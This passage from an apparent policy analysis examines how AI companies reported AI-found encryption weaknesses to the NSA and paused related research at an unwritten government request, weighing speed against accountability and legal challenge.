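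Soghoian wants NIST to speak for the government on encryption and wants independent cryptographers to get briefings that they are free to discuss. NIST has no spying mission, so its advice would be easier to trust, but the NSA can still influence it. In 2014, NIST removed a method of generating random numbers from its recommendations after leaked documents strengthened suspicions that the NSA had built a secret weakness into it. A public record of which agency asked for what would help as much as having NIST speak for the government.

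### A request that is hard to refuse

The episode is the best public evidence so far that frontier developers will bring dangerous discoveries to the intelligence community. OpenAI told no federal law enforcement agency about its 2023 breach. Three years later, it and Anthropic reported the weaknesses promptly, despite Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The companies consulted officials about what to publish and when, and users got a warning before any known attack. A reporting law could hardly have produced a faster result, and might have slowed the process by involving lawyers.

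The exchange also went mostly in one direction. The NSA learned what the companies had found, but there is no public sign that the companies received intelligence about who was trying to steal those findings, although the NSA says it is helping to protect them from spies.

The pause that followed the companies' reports looks more like regulation. Three competitors reportedly stopped a line of research because an agency asked them to, and the public has seen no written request, legal basis, end date or way to appeal. Even so, VandeHei judged the handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive.

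An unwritten request lets officials act within days and spares companies a rule that might outlast the problem, but it is hard to challenge in court. In the 1990s, when the government restricted the export of encryption software, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his code. An appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the code was protected speech, and the government loosened its rules while the case continued. A researcher who wants to resume work at Anthropic today has no government order to contest and may only be able to complain to a manager.

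It is not publicly known whether any company felt free to refuse. In June the Commerce Department had shown the government's power by taking two Anthropic models off the market. According to Caputo and colleagues, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton said on December 5 that it was critical that the companies act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". The accord is voluntary, but Clayton treated it as an obligation.

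The request was easiest to justify at the start, when officials needed time to understand the findings and warn the operators of important systems. A pause of a few weeks for that purpose resembles the delay security researchers routinely allow before publishing a flaw. The justification weakened once the warnings were public. If the NSA wants lasting control over who may study encryption with AI, it is asking for a licensing system, and Congress should decide whether to create one.
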